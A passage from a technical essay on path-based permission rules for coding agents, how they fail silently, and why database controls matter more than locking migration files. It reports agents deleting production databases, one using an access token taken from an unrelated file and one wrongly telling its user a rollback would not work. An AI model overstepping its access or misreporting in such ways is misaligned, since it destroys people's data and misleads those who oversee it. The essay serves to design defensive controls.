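In GitHub's system, the shop adds `payments/docs/**` to `allowed-files`. This creates no conflict, because the list has no entry for the rest of `payments/`. A change must also pass an independent check against a second list, of protected files. GitHub protects any file named `DESIGN.md`, anywhere in the repository, because agents take guidance from it. If the payment documentation included a `DESIGN.md`, it would pass the first check but fail the second unless the shop also excluded that name from the protected set.

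| Product | Rule added | Edit to `payments/docs/fees.md` | Edit to `payments/charge.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Edit(/payments/docs/**)` as an allow rule | Refused | Refused |
| Codex | `"payments/docs" = "write"` | Goes through | Refused |
| VS Code | `"**/payments/docs/**": true` on the last line | Probably goes through | Needs approval |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | `payments/docs/**` in `allowed-files` | Goes into the pull request | Refused |

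Other tools differ in similar ways. *Tool Permissions*, the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, says that deny patterns have the highest priority and nothing can override them. The coding agent Kilo checks rules in the order they appear in the file and applies the last match, so its *Agent Permissions* tells users to put broad rules first and exceptions after them. One of its examples denies edits to everything and then allows files ending in `.md`. If those two lines were swapped, the deny rule would match last and the agent couldn't edit any files.

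Deny-first rules are clumsy for exceptions but much easier to audit. Someone who finds `Edit(/payments/**)` among Claude Code's deny rules knows that no allow rule reopens part of that path, because a deny at any settings level overrides allows at every level. (The one loophole is that a mod, an add-on the user installs, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has neither centrally managed settings nor a business login.) In Codex, the same person has to read the whole profile for narrower entries and then check other configuration files, because a file with higher precedence can replace an entry. Where the last match wins, they have to read every later line. A team whose policy changes rarely will probably benefit more from the easy audit, while one with many mixed directories may have to move files to make deny-first rules work.

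### Mistakes that produce no error

Claude Code checks file changes only against rules written for Edit, so the correct rule for protecting payment code is `Edit(/payments/**)`, which covers all the built-in tools that change files. Because Claude Code also has a tool called Write for creating files, a developer might use `Write(/payments/**)` instead. Claude Code accepts that rule but never matches it against an edit. The startup warning for rules that name an unknown tool doesn't cover this case, because Write is a real tool.

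A team that moves from Claude Code to Codex can also block more than it intends by using "deny". In Claude Code, denying Edit still lets the agent read. In Codex, `"payments" = "deny"` blocks reading as well, and the read-only setting is `"read"`. With `"deny"`, an agent working on saved cards would have to build the new screen without seeing how charging works. It couldn't edit the payment code, but its guesses about that code would end up in `web/`.

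OpenAI says that wildcards in Codex's `read` and `write` entries are less portable on Linux and Windows, and recommends exact paths or whole subtrees. A project with a `migrations` folder in each of ten components is therefore better off with ten entries than with one `**/migrations/**`. Wildcards in `deny` entries do work on those systems, but Codex may have to list the matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth that the team sets. That list presumably misses files created after startup, such as a new secrets file.

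A correct rule can also fail to load. Claude Code reads the shared settings from the `.claude` folder in the directory where the session starts, and doesn't look in the directories above it. A developer who launches the agent in `payments/` gets none of the three deny rules, because the file that contains them is one level up. Centrally managed settings avoid this, since they apply wherever the session starts. If the older setting `sandbox_mode` remains in any active Codex configuration file, perhaps one that a developer wrote a year ago, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the shop's permission profile.

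In VS Code, the rules can load correctly and still have no effect on a session. According to Microsoft, the "Allow all" permission level skips confirmation for every action, including file edits. Sessions that run in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the repository, always use that level. The setting that contains the rules also applies only to particular harnesses. VS Code can run Claude and Codex as well as Microsoft's own agent, but Claude and Codex have their own permission modes. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says users shouldn't assume that a setting for one harness protects another.

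Each of GitHub's settings applies to one kind of output. The shop's `allowed-files` list applies when the workflow creates a pull request. If the workflow can also push to an existing pull request, that output needs its own copy of the list.

Reading the configuration won't reveal most of these mistakes, because each rule looks reasonable. Claude Code's `/permissions` command shows every rule and the file it came from, which would expose a missing settings file but not a rule that matches nothing. A more informative test is to ask the agent to add a comment to one file in each protected directory, then to create a new file there, and then to do both in `web/`. The first two requests should end in a refusal or a prompt, and the third should succeed. The tester needs to see the harness's own message, because an agent that has read a prohibition in an instruction file may decline before the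 harness checks the rule.

The trial is worth repeating after updates. In Claude Code before version 2.1.268, for instance, a deny rule whose path went through a symbolic link to a directory didn't cover the same files under their real path. Microsoft will remove one of VS Code's harnesses in February 2027, so its users will have to move their workflows to another.

### When the code changes and the list does not

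The shop's policies can go out of date when the repository changes, even if they were correct when tested. If someone adds the `refunds/` directory from the earlier example without updating the policies, the Claude Code and Codex denylists let the agent write there. VS Code also approves the edits, because `"**/*": true` matches the new directory and no later pattern overrides it. GitHub uses an allowlist, so it blocks the first pull request that touches the directory. Renaming `payments/` to `billing/` has the same results for the charging code, which the agent can then edit in the first three products but not through GitHub.

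The shop could also write allowlists for the other products. In Codex, `"." = "read"` makes the whole project read-only and `"web" = "write"` makes the `web` directory writable. In VS Code, `"**/*": false` followed by `"**/web/**": true` should require approval for edits outside `web/`, if the last or the most specific matching rule takes precedence.

This is harder in Claude Code because it checks deny rules first. A deny rule for the whole repository would block `web/` too, even if an allow rule covered it. An allow rule for `web/` alone doesn't block edits elsewhere, which go to a human or to the classifier, depending on the mode. The nearest equivalent is `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. In that mode, an allow rule for `web/` lets the agent edit only that directory. The mode also refuses every command that would have needed approval, so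 the shop would have to allow its test commands too.

An allowlist has a running cost that a denylist avoids. Suppose the shop adds twelve directories a year and one of them handles money. An allowlist blocks the agent in all twelve until someone updates it. If each refusal takes an engineer ten minutes to resolve, that is two hours a year, or $120 at $60 an hour. A denylist lets the agent work in the other eleven immediately but leaves the one that handles money unprotected. At the expected loss of $12 per change from the earlier charging example, ten changes to that directory would cost as much as a year of refusals. If agents made the mistake only a tenth as often, it would take a hundred changes, and a small shop might notice the gap before making that many.

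This calculation assumes that people respond to a refusal by adding only the directory they need. Someone tired of refusals may instead replace `web/**` with `**`, and the shop's allowlist would then no longer exclude anything. GitHub would still enforce its own list of protected files.

Some patterns cover new directories without needing an update. GitHub's rule for top-level dot-directories, for example, covers a new tool's configuration folder as soon as someone creates it. The shop could do something similar for migrations, because frameworks give those folders predictable names. In Claude Code, a deny rule for the relative pattern `migrations/**` covers any directory called `migrations` below the current one, including one in a loyalty scheme that doesn't exist yet. The any-depth matching that locked `web/payments/` by accident is useful here. It won't help with `refunds/`, because directories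 that handle money have no standard name to match.

To make it harder to forget a new directory, the shop could add a short script to its automated tests that fails when any top-level directory is on neither the protected list nor the open list. Whoever creates `refunds/` would then have to classify it before merging. The shop would keep the convenience of a denylist and still find out about new directories as promptly as with an allowlist.

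Like a denylist, an allowlist fails silently when sensitive code is added to an open directory, and the script doesn't detect the problem either. If an engineer puts the refund calculation in `lib/refunds.py`, GitHub's allowlist permits edits to it because the list includes `lib/**`, and the script passes because `lib/` is already classified.

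## Changes outside the protected paths that alter protected behaviour

Even a correct, perfectly enforced list controls only edits to the files on it. The second premise also requires those files to contain the code that decides what customers pay, who can log in and what happens to stored data, but some of the shop's code for this is in other files.

### Three changes that touch no protected file

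Someone asks the agent to tidy up `lib/`. In `lib/money.py`, the agent removes a seemingly redundant argument from a function that rounds amounts to the cent. The argument made Python round half a cent up. Without it, Python's decimal arithmetic rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, so a 5 percent tax on a $10.50 order falls from 53 cents to 52. The payment code calls this function for every charge, but only amounts that end in exactly half a cent can change, so a test that uses round prices still passes.

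Another task adds a page where customers download receipts. The shop keeps its routes, the entries that connect web addresses to the code that handles them, in `config/routes.py`. Every existing route for a customer page includes `login_required=True`. The agent copies the route for the public help page, which lacks that setting. The login check in `auth/` still works, but the receipts page never calls it, so anyone who guesses a receipt number can see what a stranger bought. If an agent left on a setting that turns off logins for testing, the whole site would lose the login check.

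The last case is a dependency update. When a customer logs in, the shop gives the browser a session token with a signature that proves the shop issued it. The code in `auth/` leaves the signing to an outside package, and `requirements.txt` records which version to install. An agent asked to update old packages raises the version number. If the new version signs tokens differently, every customer will at least have to log in again. If it also ignores the shop's old setting for the secret key and uses a published default key, strangers can forge sessions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on web applications built by agents, points out that an agent's choices of session handling and dependencies largely determine an application's security, and that often nobody reads the relevant lines.

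The shop's denylist permits all three changes. GitHub's default list would block the dependency update, and an allowlist of `web/**` would block all three. But that allowlist would still permit insecure code inside `web/`. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 14 developers' coding sessions, describes AI-written code for updating a user's profile that took the user's ID from the submitted form instead of the login session, so any user could change anyone else's profile. One developer noticed at once, but 12 of the 14 caught no security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. In the shop, that code could easily end up in `web/`, next to the profile screen.

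### Misses and false alarms

A list of protected paths classifies each change as needing human review or not. A change is sensitive if it alters what customers pay, who can log in, what each user can see, or data already in the database. Such a change deserves review even if it is correct. A miss is a sensitive change outside the protected paths, and a false alarm is a harmless change inside them, such as a corrected comment in `auth/`.

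Suppose the shop's agents attempt 100 changes in a month, each in one location. The numbers are invented.

| Location | On the list? | Changes | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payments/` | Yes | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| `auth/` | Yes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| `db/migrations/` | Yes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| `lib/money.py` | No | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `config/` | No | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| `requirements.txt` | No | 6 | 1 | 5 |
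| `web/` and everything else | No | 63 | 1 | 62 |

The list stops 12 of the 18 sensitive changes and misses the other six, or 33 percent. It also stops eight of the 82 harmless changes, a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. Engineers therefore have to deal with 20 stopped changes, of which eight, or 40 percent, didn't need their attention.

The miss rate affects *a* in the earlier formula, the share of total harm that arises in the listed paths. If every sensitive change carries the same expected harm, *a* is 12/18, or two-thirds. With the other three shares still at four-fifths, the restriction removes 34 percent of the harm, compared with 41 percent when *a* was also four-fifths. If the six missed changes are twice as harmful as the others, perhaps because shared code affects more customers, *a* falls to one-half and the restriction removes 26 percent.

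A team could fill in this table by labeling its last 100 merged changes by hand, which might take a day. Without that count, the best evidence comes from research on where sensitive code and bugs occur in other projects.

### How far security code spreads

In programming, a "concern" is anything a program has to handle, such as logins or rounding. A cross-cutting concern is one whose code is spread across many files.

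Access control, which covers both logins and permissions, is often used outside the code that defines it. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, examined 2.1 million lines of code in nine large open-source Java systems and marked every line that implemented or used a security feature. Access-control code appeared in 12 percent of the files in the median system, and the range was 2 to 40 percent. Most of the marked places were a single line, such as a permission check. About three-quarters of the marked places used access-control code defined elsewhere, and the rest implemented it.

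This supports protecting `auth/`, but only against one kind of mistake. In Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, 418 files use one package that manages access tokens. Locking the package prevents a bad edit there from affecting all 418. It doesn't prevent an edit that removes the check from one of those files, which is the same kind of mistake as on the shop's receipts page. The percentages may be somewhat high, because the lead author also marked doubtful lines. None of the nine systems is an online shop, so the study doesn't show how far charging code spreads.

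Concerns whose code is spread widely also tend to have more bugs. In *Do Crosscutting Concerns Cause Defects?*, Eaddy, Zimmermann and colleagues (2008) matched the requirements of three Java programs to the code that fulfilled them, then counted the bugs in that code. In all three, the more scattered requirements had more bugs. The most scattered requirement in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, covered the rules for looking up a name, and its code ran through 68 classes and had 73 bugs, more than any other requirement. Longer code also has more bugs, and in the other two programs length explained more of the variation than scattering did. The study shows only a correlation, and none of the three programs handles payments, but it suggests that the concerns a directory list covers worst may be among those with the most bugs.

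Version history can reveal some of these connections. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues) describes a tool that learns which parts of a project usually change together. In the Python project, for example, developers who changed a certain C function also changed a particular Python function in 10 of 11 cases. Analysis of the code alone can't detect such links. Across eight open-source projects, the tool predicted 26 percent of the other files a developer would change, and its top three suggestions included a correct location 64 percent of the time.

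These results are evidence against choosing directories by name, since related changes cross file types and programming languages. They also offer a way to improve the list. If a settings file nearly always changes along with `payments/charge.py`, it probably belongs on the list too. The method can't find a file like `lib/money.py` if nobody has changed it for years, because it relies only on past changes.

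### Where vulnerabilities and bugs concentrate

A short list of protected paths would work well if serious mistakes were concentrated in a few places. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) mapped the security fixes in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, to its 10,452 components, each roughly one source file. Only 424 components, or 4 percent, had ever needed a security fix. Over about the next six months, 149 components needed one, 68 of them for the first time.

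A list of the components with past vulnerabilities would have included 4 percent of the project and 54 percent of the components that needed fixing next. The researchers concluded that past reports predict future ones poorly, because such a list misses so many components. But the list would still be useful to a team that can protect only a small part of its code, since about 19 percent of the previously fixed components needed another fix, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest.

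The result is less encouraging for lists of directories chosen by name. Mozilla's ten most vulnerable components were in six directories, and only one of the ten had "security" in its name. Most of the others handled scripts, web pages or browser windows, so a team that picked directories because they sounded sensitive would probably have missed them.

*Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018) examined bugs in general across 100 GitHub projects. The most frequently fixed 20 percent of files were involved in about 80 percent of bug fixes. This is only weak support for a short list of files, because most fixes changed several files. When a fix included a top file, usually fewer than half of the other files it changed were in the top 20 percent. In the median project, fixes that included a top file touched 32 percent of all files. Walkinshaw and Minku suspect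 that many of the top files aren't especially faulty, and change often because so much other code depends on them. They concluded that concentrating on the top files would probably be misguided.

Both studies measured where people made repairs, which may not be where the worst mistakes start. This research supports protecting a few files that a team has chosen from its own history and dependencies, but gives little support for assuming that directories called `payments/` and `auth/` contain most of the code that can break payments and logins.

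### When the lock moves the code

The restriction can also change where the agent puts new code. Suppose someone asks for a 5 percent discount for customers who save a card. The discount naturally belongs in the function in `payments/` that calculates the total, which the agent can read but not edit. The agent can still add the discount without breaking the rule, either by calculating it in `web/checkout.py` and passing the lower amount on to be charged, or by copying the whole calculation into `lib/` and changing the copy.

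This is displacement, and it causes two problems. The shop now has pricing logic in two places, so an engineer who later changes the delivery fee in `payments/` may leave the old fee in the copy. The list also stops fewer sensitive changes. If agents make three of the 12 changes it would have stopped outside the protected paths instead, misses rise from six to nine and the miss rate from 33 to 50 percent.

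No study seems to compare the code agents write with and without a path rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. But agents duplicate code even when nothing stops them from using the original. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries, using four models and two harnesses. They counted an existing function as duplicated if the agent's new code called at least 80 percent of the functions that the existing function relied on, but not the existing function itself. The share of chains containing a duplicate rose from 13.8 percent after the first task to 50.8 percent after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

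The agents read almost all of the relevant functions they had written earlier but didn't call 14 to 33 percent of them, depending on the model and harness, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the failure to reuse code. Read access to `payments/` may therefore not be enough to make an agent reuse the code there. Reviewers may not object either. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than people's, but reviewers reacted to them less negatively.

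A path rule probably adds to this tendency only when existing code needs a small edit to do what the task requires. If the code needs no edit, the agent can call it as before. To measure the effect, researchers could run the same tasks with the relevant directory writable and then read-only, and count the duplicates in each case. "Ask" rules should cause less displacement than "deny" rules, since the agent can still get approval to make the edit in the right place.

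### Moving sensitive logic behind a narrow interface

One response is to reorganise the code so that the list of protected paths fits it better. The shop could move the rounding function into `payments/` and let the rest of the program request a charge only by passing an order number. The payment code would then look up the prices, apply discounts and tax, and round the total itself. The discount in `web/checkout.py` could no longer change a charge, because the payment code would not use any amount calculated outside it.

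The shop could require a login on every route unless a file in `auth/` lists it as public. If an agent forgot the setting on the receipts page, the page would still require a login. Session signing could go through a small function in `auth/` that states the method and key explicitly, so a new package version couldn't silently change either, though the new version could still contain a bug.

The main cost is engineering time. If the work takes 40 hours at $60 an hour, it costs $2,400, as much as two of the $1,200 double-charge mistakes from the earlier example. The shop would also get more refusals, because every new discount and public page would now need an edit to a protected file. The interface can't contain everything, either. Hermann and colleagues found that most access-control code consists of calls from elsewhere, and someone still has to write those calls correctly, so the profile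 page that trusts an ID from a form would remain a problem.

### Listing shared helpers and configuration

Adding `lib/money.py`, `config/` and `requirements.txt` to the list takes only minutes. In the table's 100 changes, the longer list would catch five of the six misses, cutting the miss rate from 33 to 6 percent. False alarms would rise from eight to 20, which is 24 percent of harmless changes and more than half of the 37 stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive each false alarm is.

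The shop could find files like `lib/money.py` by listing everything that `payments/` and `auth/` import. It could also count the places that call each function, which is the method in *Identifying Crosscutting Concerns Using Fan-in Analysis*. This method tends to find the most scattered concerns but misses others. Neither approach finds configuration flags, which have no callers, so someone has to look for them by hand or in the version history.

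The list also needs a stopping point, because the files that `payments/` imports have imports of their own, and locking the whole chain could make much of the repository read-only. Biba's strict integrity policy has the same problem.

### Tests that pin protected behavior

The shop can also check results, regardless of which files produce them. It could store 200 sample orders with the correct total for each, including several whose tax ends in half a cent, and run the checkout on all of them before every merge. The rounding edit would fail that test, and so would a displaced discount that changed any of the totals. A second test could request every route without logging in and fail if it gets access to any page that isn't on a list of public pages. A third could check that a session token signed with the wrong key is rejected. The tests and their expected results would have to be read-only.

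Harmless edits, such as correcting a comment, rarely cause false alarms here because they don't change the totals. Deliberate changes do create work. If the tax rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, most of the 200 expected amounts change, and someone has to confirm that the new ones are right. An engineer who copies the program's new output into the test without checking it could record a mistake as the correct answer. The profile mistake would still get through unless a test logged in as one customer and submitted another customer's ID.

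### Rules keyed to what a change does

A rule can also examine the content of an edit, though few existing restrictions do. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which is about keeping agents from reading certain files, observes that the available controls work by path, user account or the spelling of a command, not by purpose.

The simplest content rule looks for particular names and values. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) tests such a check on an agent's own configuration. The check protects six fields, including the one that sets where the agent may write. For another of the six, it refuses only the value that would turn off a safeguard. The shop could refuse any edit that removes `login_required=True` from a route or adds a route without it. Such a rule is easy to apply and would not block harmless edits to `config/`. But like a list of directories, it protects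 only what is listed, and the check in the study leaves every field except those six open to the agent.

A file's imports are a broader clue to whether it contains sensitive code. In Mozilla, 13 of the 14 components that imported one file had needed security fixes. A predictor that Neuhaus and colleagues based on imports and function calls found about half of the vulnerable components, and about two-thirds of its warnings were correct. A team could require review of any new file, in any directory, that imports from `payments/` or `auth/`. That would catch some payment and authentication code written outside those directories, but not a full copy that imports nothing from either.

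A model can judge less literal rules. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that, instead of writing text, return the probability that an agent's proposed action matches a rule such as "permanently deletes data" or "disables tests or checks". With one-sentence rules, the model that Beno's company later chose caught 89.3 percent of rule violations and interrupted 30.6 percent of harmless actions. With examples and counterexamples added to the rules, it caught 98.2 percent and interrupted 4.8 percent. The model typically answered in 120 milliseconds, at $0.46 per thousand requests, so 200 actions a day would cost about 9 cents. The time needed to write and check good examples is a larger burden than the fee.

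Those error rates are much lower than the ones in the shop's table, but they were measured on synthetic actions, and the company sells a product based on this method. The task was also easier than the shop's, because a command that deletes files is recognizable on its own, whereas nothing in the rounding edit shows that every charge depends on it. In the main tests, the models received only the proposed action and basic details such as the working directory. To judge the rounding edit, a model would also need the code that calls the function, and none of these tests measured how well a model would judge such an edit with that code.

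For a small shop, the login default and the sample orders are probably the best places to start. They address the receipts page and the rounding edit without adding `config/` or `lib/` to the list, and neither requires predicting where an agent will put its code. It is also reasonable to add `requirements.txt` to the list, because few ordinary tasks require changing it.

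## Editing a migration and running it

The third premise is that blocking edits to files prevents the harm. This premise is weakest for migrations, because they cause damage when they run, and a path rule only restricts edits to the files.

### From schema change to live database

The saved-card job starts with the schema, which describes the database's tables and their columns. Suppose the shop keeps its schema as Python code in `lib/models.py`. The agent adds a column for saved cards there. A migration tool then compares the new schema with the old one and generates `db/migrations/0042_saved_cards.sql`, a script that adds the column to the database.

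Generated migration scripts need checking because the tool only compares two versions of the schema. If the agent renames `billing_address` to `invoice_address`, the comparison shows one column removed and another added. Replit, which makes a coding agent and hosts the apps people build with it, tells users to confirm a rename when they publish, because otherwise the old column's data is lost.

Once an engineer has reviewed the script, someone tries it on another database. In *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, a guide from the database-tool company Prisma, Sundarani (2026) has the agent do this before it proposes the change. The agent creates an empty temporary database, applies every migration in order and runs the tests. This shows that the script runs and that the code works with the new structure, but it can't reveal problems that depend on existing data. If the script required every customer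 to have a saved card, it would succeed on an empty table but fail on a live one where some customers had none. Replit lets users test the migration on real records in a temporary copy of the production database.

To run the migration in production, the migration tool needs a connection string, which contains the database's address and usually a username and password. The tool checks its ledger, a database table listing the migrations that have already run, then runs the new ones and adds them to the ledger. If the release goes badly, someone may run a rollback script, which reverses the migration.

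| Step | Does a read-only `db/migrations/` stop the agent? |
|---|---|
| Changing the schema in `lib/models.py` | No |
| Writing or generating a new migration | Yes, if the rule also covers files that commands create |
| Running a migration on a copy | No |
| Running a migration in production | No |
| Running an existing rollback script | No |
| Editing a migration that has already run | Yes, on the same condition |
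| Updating a database directly from the schema | No |

The last row covers commands that skip migration files. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), another Prisma article, explains that these commands change a database to match the schema in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. Developers use them on test databases, but they work on any database the agent can connect to. Madden cites a case in which a request about one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed at production. A rule for the migrations directory would probably have made no difference, though a rule for the schema file might have stopped the job at its first step.

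### Rollbacks and edited migrations

The rollback for the earlier `billing_address` migration recreates the column but not the addresses, because the script was written before the migration ran and contains only the column's name and type. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a team may be able to recover deleted rows by replaying the database's transaction log, but it needs a backup to restore a dropped table.

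Rollbacks can also destroy data. If the shop reverses the saved-card migration a week after release, the rollback script deletes the column and every card customers saved that week. An agent told to undo the last release could do this without editing any file, by running a script that an engineer had written and approved months earlier.

Editing a migration that has already run causes a different problem, because the edit doesn't reach the live database. Suppose `0017_refunds.sql` created a table that stores refunds in whole dollars, and an agent corrects the script to store cents. The live database's ledger lists migration 17 as run, so the migration tool skips it and production still stores whole dollars. Every new test database is built from the corrected script and stores cents, so the tests pass on a structure that production doesn't have. The proper fix is a new migration that converts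 the existing column.

Some tools detect the mismatch, but detection hasn't always helped. Madden says that for years, when a database had drifted from its migrations, Prisma offered to reset it, which deletes all the data. Prisma stopped offering this in version 6.5. In a project using an earlier version, an agent that made a small correction to an old script could then have emptied the database by accepting one prompt. A read-only directory prevents the correction and causes little inconvenience here, because there is rarely a good reason to edit a migration that has already run.

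### Agents that destroyed live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from the live database during a freeze on code changes and other actions. The agent was working in development but could reach production. Lemkin recovered the data himself, after the agent wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Making the whole repository read-only would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent ran commands directly on the database.

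Alexey Grigorev's loss, which Fortune (2026) covered in March, came closer to involving a file. Grigorev, who runs the data course site DataTalks.Club, gave his own account in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He asked Claude Code to set up a second site on Amazon's cloud using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev's new laptop didn't have that file, so Terraform began to duplicate what he already had.

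While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the real state file over from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it in the working folder. The agent then suggested telling Terraform to destroy everything listed in its state file, and Grigorev agreed, unaware that the list now included production. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held two and a half years of records. Amazon had kept a hidden copy and took about a day to make it available. The shop's three-directory list would not have helped Grigorev. A rule that protected the Terraform folder might have, if it also covered commands that unpack archives.

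In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Crane's account of the incident. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions in production.

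Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and rental customers arrived that Saturday to find no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. A file rule would not have blocked the agent's request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway.

Two database wipes reported in July 2026 happened during work on migrations. At Wisp, which makes publishing software, an agent used Prisma to compare the repository's migrations with the live database. For this comparison, Prisma needs a disposable shadow database, which it empties and then rebuilds from the migration files. The agent gave it the production database as the shadow database. The connection string, with full owner rights, was in a settings file left over from an earlier debugging session.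 The plan in the agent's log was "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes". The agent seems not to have edited or written any files, but the command emptied every part of the database that Prisma managed.

The same mistake wiped the database of a developer's personal website on July 28. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and let it run commands and repair the schema and content. The wipe affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 listings. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated migrations folder, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared completely. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

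A read-only migrations folder would not have prevented that wipe, and it could make the folder more likely to be out of date. If an agent can't add a migration but still updates the database directly from the schema, the live database will have changes that the migration files don't record. This makes the files a poor guide for anyone who has to rebuild the database.

File rules do protect valuable data when it is stored in files. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. A read-only rule for the syllabus would have saved it if the rule had covered every way the agent could delete files.

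### What the cases imply for the third premise

None of the five database losses depended on an edit to a migration, so a read-only `db/migrations/` would not have prevented any of them. These cases suggest that *b* in the earlier formula, the share of the harm that depends on an edit to a listed file, could be low for databases.

Published cases probably understate *b*, though. When an agent writes a bad migration, an engineer approves it and a release job runs it, the failure looks like an ordinary bug, and the team may never mention the agent. An incident in which an agent empties a database in seconds is more likely to make the news.

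Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, sorted 7,246 public records of AI incidents and found 137 cases of real-world damage. Of these, 65 were deletions, mostly by coding agents working without a confirmation step. The deletions include files and Git history as well as databases, and the study doesn't separate harm done by running commands from harm that began with an edited file, so this larger count doesn't settle the question either. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security products.

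### Controls on execution

The most direct control is to keep production credentials out of the agent's environment. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the credentials from connecting to the database and running any command. Replit responded to Lemkin's loss by separating development and production databases automatically. The agent's sessions now get the connection string for the development database, and the published app gets a different one.

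Separation fails if someone leaves a credential where the agent can find it, as happened at Wisp and PocketOS. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends giving each agent session a separate working copy with its own settings file, and keeping the owner's connection string outside that copy. Prisma's *How to Use AI Safely and Responsibly* adds that any credential with write access should expire quickly. Tokens should permit only what the task needs. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited like this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

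Agents sometimes need to look at production, for instance to find out how many customers have no billing address. A read-only database role allows that. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, Wisp's recipe looks like this for the shop:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader WITH LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
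```

`SELECT` lets the role read rows, but nothing here lets it change them or drop the shop's tables, so the database would have rejected an attempt to reset Wisp's tables. The last line covers only tables that exist when it runs, so the agent can't read a new table until someone grants access. The role also lets the agent read customers' personal data, so the shop may want to leave out some tables.

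An agent can experiment with migrations in a throwaway database. Sundarani warns that an agent without one will use whatever connection string it finds in the project. Prisma's temporary databases need no account and are deleted automatically after 72 hours, so a bad migration there damages nothing of value.

A team can also use separate credentials for planning a change and applying it. The agent gets a read-only credential, which is enough to work out what a migration would do. A release job, started by a human, holds the credential that can write. Grigorev mentions Atlantis, a tool that works this way for Terraform, but considers it excessive for a person working alone. He chose simpler protections: settings that block deletion of the database, a separate Terraform project for the new site, and a nightly backup stored where deleting the database can't affect it.

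Prisma plans a service that would run migrations on the company's servers, so neither the developer nor the agent would hold the database credentials. The service could test a migration on a copy of the production database, and it would back up the real database before running the migration there. This would prevent accidents like the one at Wisp. But if the agent can request a production run with its own token, it could still get a harmful migration applied, so a human would need to approve the request.

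Some database tools require a human's consent before they destroy data. Since version 6.15.0, released in August 2025, Prisma's command-line tool has detected when popular agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are running it. It refuses if one of them tries to force a database reset, and instructs the agent to stop, explain the danger and get the user's explicit consent. Sundarani points out that the check covers only Prisma's own destructive commands, so an agent can still drop a table through another database program. The user's consent also reaches the tool through the agent, so this check is weaker than an approval that a person gives separately.

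The July wipes exposed another gap, since both came from a comparison command rather than a reset. Madden says that Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database. It labels every operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, and it runs a migration only if the database is at the exact version the migration starts from. These are the vendor's descriptions of its own product, but the labels would help the shop distinguish a script that adds a column from one that drops a column, which a path rule can't do.

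Delayed deletion helps when the other controls fail. Railway now holds every deletion request for 48 hours so the customer can cancel it. The delay covers only deletions that Railway carries out. In a support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables from inside the database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole storage volume.

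### If credentials are separate, is the lock pointless?

An agent that can't connect to production can still cause damage by writing a faulty migration that somebody else runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents' database mistakes would cost the shop $1,000 a year, with $600 coming from commands that agents run on the live database and $400 from faulty migrations that go out in normal releases. Separating credentials can prevent the $600 loss and locking the migration files can't, so it makes sense to separate credentials first.

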